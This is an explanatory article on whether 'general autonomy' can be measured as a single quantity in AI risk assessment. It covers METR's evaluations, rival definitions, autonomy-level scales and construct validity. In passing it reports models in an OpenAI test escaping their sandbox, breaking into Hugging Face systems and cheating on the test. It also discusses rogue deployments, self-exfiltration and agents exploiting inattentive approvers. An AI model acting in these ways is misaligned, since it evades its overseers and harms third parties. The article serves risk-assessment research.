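# General autonomy as a measurable quantity in AI risk assessment

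## What is general autonomy, and why do risk assessors want to measure it?

In AI risk assessment, general autonomy is the supposed ability of an AI system to act effectively on its own across many situations. Whether this is one ability or a loose collection of separate ones is an open question. Assessors use the term because they need to estimate how much each new model could do if nobody helped it or stopped it.

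Risk assessors include safety staff at AI companies, independent testers and regulators. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. Loss of control means, roughly, that humans can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. A system that can't make progress without human help is unlikely to cause this, so assessors want to know early on how much it can do alone.

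Autonomy here refers to how a system is engineered and deployed, not whether it is conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, distinguishes between a system that answers a question and then stops, and one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without approval at every stage. The second kind of system has more chances to turn a single instruction into a series of actions with real consequences.

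### Basic concepts

Assessors usually test an agent, which is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. For example, a chatbot can suggest a restaurant, but an agent can also open a booking site to reserve a table for Friday and try another restaurant if the first is full.

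The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the "harness". It supplies tools, memory and instructions, much as an employer gives a new employee a laptop, a notebook and a written brief. Like the employee, the model would get far less done without them.

This makes it hard to find out the most a model can do. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) that its basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but was not enough for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A more elaborate scaffold significantly raised the model's performance. METR added that nobody can prove an elicitation technique is beyond improvement. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or poor elicitation.

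A task battery is a fixed set of tasks whose results testers combine to measure something broader than any one of them. In a driving test, for example, the examiner asks for a parallel park, a roundabout and an emergency stop, and judges from these few manoeuvres whether the candidate can drive.

A threat model describes a route from an AI system's abilities or behaviour to a specific harm. A householder might make a simple one by describing how a burglar notices a week's post on the mat, concludes that the house is empty, forces the back door and leaves with the jewellery. The householder can then see what the burglar needs at each step and where a better lock would help. Threat models also help assessors avoid treating every impressive skill as a danger. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter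 Musheno argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

Assessors also separate capability, which is what a system can do when someone assigns it a task and equips it well, from propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Most adults are able to shoplift, for example, but few do. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, treats loss of control as requiring both the ability to take control and a tendency to use that ability. Tests of general autonomy have mostly measured capability. Testers assign a goal and watch how far the agent gets. METR explained in *Resources*, the 2024 page that introduced its test materials, that it had tried to avoid tasks where success depends heavily on a model's "disposition".

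### The human bottleneck

The main reason for treating autonomy as a risk in itself is that it can remove one limit on how much harm anyone can organise: the need for human labour. A large fraud or cyberattack has traditionally needed skilled and willing people, who need rest, to write the code, rent the servers, answer the messages and repair whatever breaks. An AI system that gives good advice makes some of this easier, but a person must still carry out each step. An agent that can do the whole job doesn't need that person.

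METR built its 2024 example protocol for testing models around this idea. The protocol targets systems that can accomplish substantial harmful tasks from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck". This wording allows human help that the system obtains itself, for instance by hiring or manipulating people. An agent that pays a stranger to pass an identity check still counts as acting end to end.

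Copying makes the problem larger, because a second copy of an agent needs only more computing power, whereas training a second skilled criminal takes years. One question METR left open is what hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents might do if they had become hard to shut down. An ability that looks modest in one agent, such as a few hours of competent programming, could matter a great deal at that scale.

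None of this requires the AI system to escape or to develop harmful goals. METR points out that a human can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and then prompt or retrain the model to carry out harmful tasks autonomously. The case for measuring autonomy therefore doesn't depend on whether AI systems will ever turn against their makers, because a highly autonomous model that was stolen and obeyed the thief would still be dangerous. CSIS likewise notes that danger and misalignment can each occur without the other.

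The two can also occur together. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to CSIS, people may have supplied the underlying objective, but the models worked out much of how to achieve it on their own.

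The argument is strongest for harms limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. This is often true of cyberattacks, which take place entirely on computers. The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because an agent that can work for a month without help would still need enriched uranium. Some serious risks also require little autonomy, and METR excluded several from its protocol for this reason. They include advice that enables more people to engineer a pandemic, and exceptional skill in one narrow science that makes new weapons possible. A low autonomy score would not show that either risk is low. Harm also depends on an agent's permissions and supervision. A capable agent with little access and close supervision may do less damage than a less capable one with broad access to a company's systems.

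Risk assessors want to measure general autonomy partly to get early warning of danger. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposal for grading self-directed behaviour, criticises the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI for considering autonomy only at the point where it becomes dangerous. A graded score could show how close a model is to that point and how fast its successors are approaching it. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure so that developers could extrapolate it and keep a margin of safety.

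METR was chiefly worried about cyberattacks, automated AI research, and replication and adaptation, but it also included more generic tasks because it expected performance on the dangerous ones to depend on a model's general autonomous capabilities. If that guess is right, an agent that cannot follow a plan for an hour will fail at all three, and a tester who finds that weakness does not need to test each one separately. METR made its tasks easier than the real activities, so failure on them is good evidence that a model lacks dangerous autonomous capabilities, but success does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

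### From replication to general autonomy

The tests began with a narrower concern, that a model might be able to replicate on its own. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wanted to know whether a program built on the model, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC's preliminary finding was that it could not do so effectively. OpenAI called this the ability to "autonomously replicate" and linked it to self-replicating computer worms such as the Morris worm of 1988.

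By the end of that year the team had a name for the whole cluster. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. The label covers four abilities:

- earning money
- obtaining computing power
- installing and improving oneself on that computing power
- changing strategy after failure.

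The first three describe a plan that a rogue program might follow. Changing strategy after failure is useful in almost any task, so including it starts to turn a test of replication into a test of general competence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, to mean making or maintaining copies.

In 2024 METR released a task suite that covered much more than replication. The tasks ranged from questions that take a person a few minutes to projects that take an experienced human a week, and included repairing a Linux server, reproducing machine-learning papers and finding duplicate transactions in payment data. METR acknowledged that the tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models". It suggested that they measured something more like the ability to do engineering and research autonomously, at a professional level, across a variety of domains.

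Terminology was becoming less precise elsewhere too. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had a risk category called "model autonomy", which included tests for self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), self-improvement and resource acquisition. But it described outside testers as checking for risks from "general autonomous capabilities". By February 2025, METR was referring to "our general autonomy tasks", a suite of 83 tasks, 76 of them from its September 2024 report on OpenAI's o1-preview.

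METR soon changed its headline figure from a score on its task suite to a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) applied this measure to 170 tasks. When announcing the work, METR argued that task length makes benchmarks more useful for forecasting because very weak and very strong models can be compared on one scale. A figure in hours is also easier for the public to understand than an autonomy score, but it gives less information about the kind of ability behind it.

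METR's *Evaluation reports* lists thirteen assessments between March 2023 and November 2025, each about one model or a few related ones. In early 2026 METR widened the scope from models to the agents running inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was concerned about a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing about it or allowing it. It asked whether the companies' agents had a motive for starting one, and whether they also had the means and the opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

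In such a review, a capability score mainly helps to assess means. Assessing motive requires evidence about propensity, and opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. A task battery measures neither. For risks from misalignment, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic reviews of whole companies as much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. Tests of individual models have continued, and their results feed into the wider reviews.

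By then, "general autonomy" had several meanings, and it had become the name of a test suite before anyone had agreed on one. On its 2024 resources page, METR described a separate set of tasks, which it had used to study elicitation, as not closely tied to "any threat model beyond general autonomy", as though general autonomy were itself a route to harm. The DeepSeek report used the phrase both for an underlying ability that limits performance on more dangerous work and as the name of the tasks. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. Uuk and colleagues list autonomy and generality as separate components of "agency", alongside the complexity of a system's goals, so a system could in principle have plenty of one and little of the other.

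## How do the rival definitions of autonomy differ?

Writers on AI use "autonomy" in four main senses. The first is unaided task completion, which means finishing assigned work without human help. The second is freedom from oversight, or how much people allow a system to do without their approval or review. The third is having self-directed goals, which means forming, keeping or changing goals that nobody assigned. The fourth is self-maintenance, a system's ability to keep itself running by obtaining money, computing power and other resources.

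People, too, can meet one of the four definitions without meeting the others. A seventeen-year-old apprentice may be able to close a company's accounts without help, but still need a manager's signature for every payment, work only towards targets the manager sets, and live on their parents' money.

### Unaided task completion

METR's task suites measure whether an agent can complete tasks without help after receiving its instructions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its agents, describes METR's later time-horizon tests as an idealised setting with no human interaction. Scores from such tests therefore don't measure how closely people would supervise the same agent at work.

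It also doesn't matter who chose the task. One task in the example protocol from METR (2024) is to build a phishing site with a plausible domain name, login page and email. An agent that does this on a tester's instructions has succeeded, even if it would never have done it unprompted.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) borrow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between positive and negative freedom, which helps separate ability from permission. They describe positive freedom as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, and negative freedom as the absence of certain external constraints. A surgeon in prison can still operate unaided but isn't free to leave. METR's tests measure something close to positive freedom, while people who define autonomy as freedom from oversight are concerned with negative freedom.

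### Freedom from oversight

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the most detailed account of this second sense in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they imagine one agent, with the same model, tools and computer at every level, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

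- Operator (level 1): the user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- Collaborator (level 2): the user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can edit what the agent produces or take over any part of it.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
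- Approver (level 4): the agent contacts the user only when it can't get past an obstacle alone, for instance because it needs a password or permission for a consequential action.
- Observer (level 5): the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a much weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined work. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations unsupervised in the background all day.

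"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that outside bodies, such as government agencies or non-profit organisations, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

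Such a certificate would be useful to a company choosing an agent, but it has gaps as a guide to human oversight. The "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, so an agent could consult its user at every step without involving any person. Human approvers also become observers in practice if they approve requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may do this, and that a misaligned agent could exploit it. An agent can also act with freedom that nobody designed it to have, as in the rogue deployments that METR considered in 2026.

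Testing an agent's level is also harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, testers repeat the tasks with increasing involvement, starting with simple approvals, and assign a level based on how much the agent needed to pass. The result therefore depends partly on capability, although the levels were supposed to be independent of it. For example, a weak agent designed never to consult anyone is level 5 by definition, but if the tasks were hard, it would fail the unaided round and receive a lower level.

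### Reading oversight from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the scaffold's code to try to avoid running agents. They rated five features as giving lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of these, the actions the agent can take and the environment it can reach, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight: how the code controls interactions between agents, when it brings in a human, and how easily people can see what is happening.

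Their pilot used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, because it makes many of these choices explicit settings. One setting controls human input. With "always", the agent seeks input after every step; with "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop; with "never", it doesn't wait for a person once it has started. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer from which it can't directly alter the rest of the machine.

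Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. They put eight in the highest band for actions, meaning that the agents could run arbitrary code, and seven in the highest band for human involvement, meaning that the agents never consulted the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the framework's settings.

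The method is inexpensive and can assess a dangerous agent without running it. But a setting can be misleading about what the user controls. For example, one agent may talk to the user while it runs many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also could not say whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, because the answer may depend on what the approval covers. The five features also leave out the model itself, so replacing only the model, even with a much stronger one, would not change the application's score.

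### Autonomy as one dimension among four

Cihon and colleagues count an agent's possible impact as part of its autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two, defining autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy as the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. An AI financial adviser that can carry out trades has more efficacy than one that can only recommend them. Their framework also includes goal complexity, which is how well an agent can break a difficult aim into parts, put them in order and balance them against each other, and generality, which is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

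Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each dimension from 0 to 5 and apply the grades to four systems, including AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

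These grades are two researchers' judgements, not test results, but they show the difficulty with the phrase "general autonomy". The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but less generality than either chatbot. AlphaGo has the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it can only play Go. A single score for general autonomy would require a decision about how much generality makes up for a missing level of autonomy, and the grades provide no basis for making it.

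The autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates to one that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Each step up both adds ability and removes supervision, so a very able agent that works under tight supervision has no obvious place on the scale.

### Conflicting scales

Usage was still unsettled in September 2026, when Lassiter and Bent published *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of definitions and tests. They found no standard definition even of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is close to unaided task completion. Anthropic's definition emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that chose every step itself but failed the task would fit Anthropic's definition better than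 OpenAI's.

The compendium sets out four scales of autonomy, and two of them use the word "consultant" for opposite roles. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a consultant at level 2, where it gives substantial help when a person asks for it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant at level 3, and the agent asks the human for help. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses four grades, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts with no human involvement.

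Some scales differ on whether asking for help makes an agent more or less autonomous. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, uses a scale by Mirsky. An agent reaches level 3 on this scale only if it can recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a human. The study puts its agents at level 2 because they could not do this reliably. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, an agent that never hands over control is at the top. An agent ranks higher on Mirsky's scale for judging its own limits well, which is a capability, while Feng's scale measures how little the user has to do.

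The term "fully autonomous" is also unclear. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply the term to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. By that standard, several of the AutoGen applications that could run arbitrary code in early 2025 were already close to fully autonomous.

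### Self-directed goals

In philosophy, autonomy (from the Greek for "self" and "law") usually means self-government. On one influential view, associated with Harry Frankfurt, self-government requires the ability to reflect on one's own desires. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example, a dog may simply eat when it is hungry, but a person can notice that they eat when anxious, wish that they didn't, and adopt a rule about it.

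As early as 1997, Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as one that acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Later authors often classify goal-setting separately from autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to generate one's own goals at the top of their scale for goal complexity, not their scale for autonomy. Lassiter and Bent list it under goal-directed behaviour, where they reproduce a scale of "volition" by Chiappetta and Mahari. That scale ranges from systems that act only when prompted to systems that sustain self-directed activity across many contexts.

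Mitchell and colleagues doubt that today's agents have any agency in the philosophical sense. They start from the common view that an agent acts intentionally, for reasons explained by its beliefs and desires. AI systems are not known to have these mental states, so they appear to lack the basic characteristics of agency. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer to write about levels of autonomy, meaning how much control people have given up, rather than agency.

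One weakness of the argument is that a lack of evidence for beliefs and desires does not show that a system has none. The argument also depends on a demanding definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reply in effect that a robot can cross a room and pursue complicated aims there without having beliefs about the room as a person would, and they count that as agency. For a risk assessor, the behaviour matters more than the label. If an agent kept working towards a goal after its user had cancelled that goal, the user would have a problem whether or not a philosopher would call the agent self-governing.

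Intermediate goals are harder for assessors to classify. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight, and the agent decides to open an account with the airline. The user didn't explicitly assign that goal, but it serves the one they did assign. Most useful agents set such goals constantly, so assessors who counted them as self-directed would find self-directed goals everywhere. A useful definition therefore has to exclude goals that are only steps towards the assigned one, at least where the user would accept them.

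### Self-maintenance

Self-maintenance is the definition of autonomy closest to the original concern about replication, and it covers much of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In its 2024 protocol, METR referred to a preliminary study of what an AI system would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own processors at scale, though METR thought autonomous AI research by AI systems might be a greater concern.

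An agent can maintain itself without having goals of its own. For example, it could be maintaining itself because a person gave it some money and told it to keep a server running for as long as possible. Being skilled at other work also doesn't mean an agent can maintain itself. It might write excellent software for a week, then stop when its owner's credit card expired.

Authors often combine these ideas. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, introduces autonomy as the capacity to plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. In the same paragraph, it adds the ability to acquire resources and evade shutdown, and then the possibility that a conscious model would pursue its own goals, so all four senses appear under one heading.

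### Three systems compared

An example shows how much the choice of definition matters. A hypothetical company uses a strong AI model to repair its software, and an engineer must approve every action. The company also has a simple, unsupervised bot that emails meeting reminders. At night, a second copy of the strong model gets a list of faults to fix and may act freely until the engineer returns in the morning. The table ranks the three systems from most autonomous (1) to least (3) under each definition.

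| Definition | Strong model, every action approved | Weak bot, unsupervised | Strong agent, overnight job | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided task completion | Joint 1 | 3 | Joint 1 | The two strong systems use the same model, and testers would remove the approval step |
| Freedom from oversight | 3 | 1 | 2 | Nobody checks the bot; the engineer reviews the overnight work in the morning |
| Self-directed goals | Tied | Tied | Tied | People assigned all three goals |
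| Self-maintenance | 2 | 3 | 1 | The overnight agent could restart its own crashed program; the supervised model would need approval; the bot could not do it |

The bot ranks first for freedom from oversight but last for unaided task completion and self-maintenance. The supervised model ranks joint first for unaided task completion but last for freedom from oversight. Some rankings also depend on how strictly one applies the definition. If intermediate goals counted as self-directed, the overnight agent would rank first for self-direction, because it chooses its own steps for hours, and the bot would rank last. None of the three pays its own bills, so the self-maintenance ranking compares small differences near the bottom of the scale.

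Ratings of real agents show the same pattern as the bot example. Anthropic had its Claude model rate the autonomy of real agents' actions from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while deploying fixes to live web applications, which is much harder, averaged 4.8.

### What describes the model and what describes the deployment

Unaided task completion depends mainly on the model and the scaffold that testers give it. Freedom from oversight depends on the deployment: who set up the agent, what permissions it has and who is watching. A tendency to form or keep unassigned goals belongs mostly to the model, but the deployment can strengthen or weaken it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, for example, that poor memory severely limits a model's ability to pursue long-term goals, and a scaffold can supply the missing memory. Self-maintenance depends heavily on both the model and the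 deployment. A model may know how to rent a server, but it can't do so without a network connection and a way to pay. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* likewise attributes an agent's behaviour to its model, instructions, tools and environment working together.

A risk assessment that covered only the deployment could miss how quickly a deployment can change. The supervised model and the overnight agent in the example are the same model with different permissions, and the engineer could turn one into the other in seconds. An assessment that covered only the model would rate the two as equally dangerous, even though only the overnight agent could delete the company's files without asking.

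Feng and colleagues use an example to show why safety thresholds need both kinds of information. A company treats the ability to earn money autonomously as a sign of danger. One agent earns money alone and crosses the threshold. Another needs a user to click "approve" once, so it falls below the threshold and the company classes it as safer. In practice the risks are similar, since anyone who wanted the money would click.

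The decision determines which information matters more. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to look mainly at the model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the approval steps. A hospital deciding whether an agent may reorder medicines already knows which model it will use, and can reduce the risk most directly by limiting what the agent may buy and having a pharmacist check the orders.

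## What would show that autonomy is one measurable quantity?

Testers can't observe autonomy directly. They watch an agent repair a server, abandon a payment form and finish a report, then infer how autonomous it is. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. They call a property that can only be inferred a "construct", and they use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct.

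*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to gather this evidence. In one of its examples, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.) The tester can use the scores to predict sweating without saying what the test measures. But if the tester says it measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition instead. The tester then needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and their scores are unrelated to their career plans, anxiety is the better explanation.

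Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relationships around a construct its "nomological network". People have to agree on most of that network before one test can satisfy them all. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that high scorers repress their hostility would support the test for the second psychologist and count against it for the first.

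Evidence of autonomy in one of its four senses may not be evidence of it in another, so anyone who claims to have measured autonomy has to choose a sense first. Unaided task completion is the most promising candidate for a single quantity, because testers can at least score it on many different tasks.

### When the test becomes the definition

A test meant to measure an ability can end up defining it, as in an early version of Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defined early signs of autonomous self-replication ability as a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks in an appendix. A commenter asked Anthropic to apply the 50% to the capabilities the tasks were meant to test, rather than to the tasks themselves. Otherwise, if Anthropic's testers failed to bring out an ability that a model had, the company could conclude that the model, by definition, lacked it.

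A company needs a rule for when to act, and 50% on a list of tasks may be a sensible one. A hospital might likewise isolate any patient whose thermometer reads above 38°C. But nobody at the hospital would define fever as a reading on that thermometer, because a broken thermometer can read low when a patient has a fever.

Temperature also shows how a measure can improve on the idea it started from. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged heat by touch, and valued the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with those judgments. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. By then, people could use the thermometer to correct judgments made by touch. They could eventually use an autonomy score to correct testers' impressions in the same way, but only if they treat it as a fallible indicator in the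 meantime.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about content concerns whether the tasks represent everything the tester wants to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, says a test can fall short by being too narrow and missing important parts of the construct, or by picking up something irrelevant to it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that METR's earlier work was narrow, because every task behind the original time-horizon trend involved software engineering or research. An agent could do well on all of those tasks and still be unable to do other kinds, such as settling a dispute with a landlord.

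Irrelevant factors can lower or raise a score. An agent may fail to rent a server only because it can't read the blurred letters in an identity check, or it may succeed because it saw the solution during training. The way testers combine scores also matters because, as Messick notes, a total lets strong performance on some skills make up for weak performance on others. An agent that programs very well but never notices its own mistakes could get the same total as one that is moderately good at both, although only the second is likely to finish a long job.

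Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They suggest measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other more than how polite they were.

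An experiment on animals' drives is even closer to the situation with AI agents. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated measurements of either drive on the wheel. Hunger measured on the wheel and hunger measured with a different apparatus correlated at only 0.48. A scaffold could have the same effect as the wheel. If testers run two task batteries through one scaffold and the scores agree, part of the agreement may come from how well each model works with that scaffold. Agreement among a battery, expert judgements of agents' work and records of unaided work at several companies would be much stronger evidence.

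Discriminant evidence shows that a measure differs from measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske's standard example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its parts, such as memory for faces and sense of humour, correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. They often correlated more strongly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. An autonomy battery would fail in the same way if it ranked AI models exactly as a general knowledge quiz did, though it might still be useful under a less misleading name.

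Predictive evidence compares a score with a later outcome. A developer could give ten agents a battery of autonomy tests in March, then count how often a person had to intervene to help each one in April. To justify a separate autonomy score, the battery would have to predict those interventions better than a general capability score did. Risk assessors most need this kind of evidence for catastrophes, but it is hardest to get there because they can't wait for a model to cause one before checking the prediction.

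Builders of AI benchmarks often skip this work. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the review found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### A trait or an index

Even a useful score may not correspond to one underlying property. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, contrast constructs that cause their indicators with constructs that are built from them. Psychologists usually treat dominance as a trait that causes people's questionnaire answers, so a dominant person agrees that they would make a good military leader because they are dominant. Socioeconomic status is an index that researchers build from income, education and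 neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

If autonomy is a trait, it should fit the one-factor model, which statisticians write as:

**score = loading × trait + error**

The trait is an agent's level of autonomy, which is the same for every task. The loading is how strongly a task depends on that trait. The error covers everything else, such as luck and skills specific to the task. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies this model to AI benchmarks and compares it with the opposite assumption, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability.

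The one-factor model predicts that if all scores are on a common scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings. Suppose four tasks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation should be 0.72 between tasks 1 and 2 and 0.30 between tasks 3 and 4, and the product of these is 0.216. It should be 0.54 between tasks 1 and 3 and 0.40 between tasks 2 and 4, and their product is also 0.216. If the two products clearly differed in real data, one factor would not be enough, even if every correlation were positive.

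The model also implies that success on one task is unrelated to success on another once autonomy is held constant. Among agents with exactly the same autonomy, knowing which ones can repair a server should not help predict which ones can negotiate a refund.

An index implies no such predictions. A committee could define an autonomy index as 50% task completion, 30% recovery from failure and 20% ability to obtain resources, even if the three were unrelated. The table compares the two views.

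| | Autonomy as a trait | Autonomy as an index |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between tasks | Must follow from the loadings | Can follow any pattern |
| An agent becomes more autonomous | Scores should rise on all tasks that depend on the trait | One component may rise alone |
| Testers remove a task | The estimate becomes less precise | The meaning of the score may change |
| Weights | Testers estimate them from the correlations | People choose them, or fit them to an outcome they want to predict |

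An index can be good for making decisions, but its users have to defend the weights and can't assume that a high score on the parts they measured implies a high score on a part they left out. METR's guess that dangerous tasks all depend on general autonomous capabilities requires autonomy to be closer to a trait, because METR uses failure on some tasks to draw conclusions about others.

A good fit to the one-factor model doesn't prove that the trait exists. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The answers fitted a standard model of ability perfectly, although nobody has an ability to toss heads. *The concept of validity* (2004), by the same three researchers, sets a stricter standard: a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Meeting that standard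 for autonomy would require experiments that change the supposed trait to see whether many different scores change with it.

### Autonomy scales in robotics

Engineers have tried to grade the autonomy of machines since the 1970s. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea robots. The levels mainly measure freedom from oversight. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

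Sheridan later helped to split the single scale into four. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rated a system separately on gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system might collect and analyse scans with no human involvement but leave every treatment decision to a doctor. It would have a high level of automation for the first two functions and a low level for the other two, so an average would not match its level on any of the four.

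The ALFUS framework for unmanned vehicles, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the vehicle's independence from humans. A drone that photographs an empty field with no operator is more independent than one that searches a collapsed building with occasional human guidance, but the second drone has a more complex mission in a more difficult environment. As with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, an overall ranking would need weights for the axes, which would make it an index.

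In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop relying on levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator. A single mission can also combine functions that need very different amounts of human control.

This history is a reason not to rate deployments on a single scale, but it doesn't show that AI models lack a common ability. Robot designers can set the level of automation for each function separately, but a general-purpose AI model's abilities develop together during training. Those abilities could therefore have a common cause, even if the permissions users give the model don't.

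### Autonomy as a disposition

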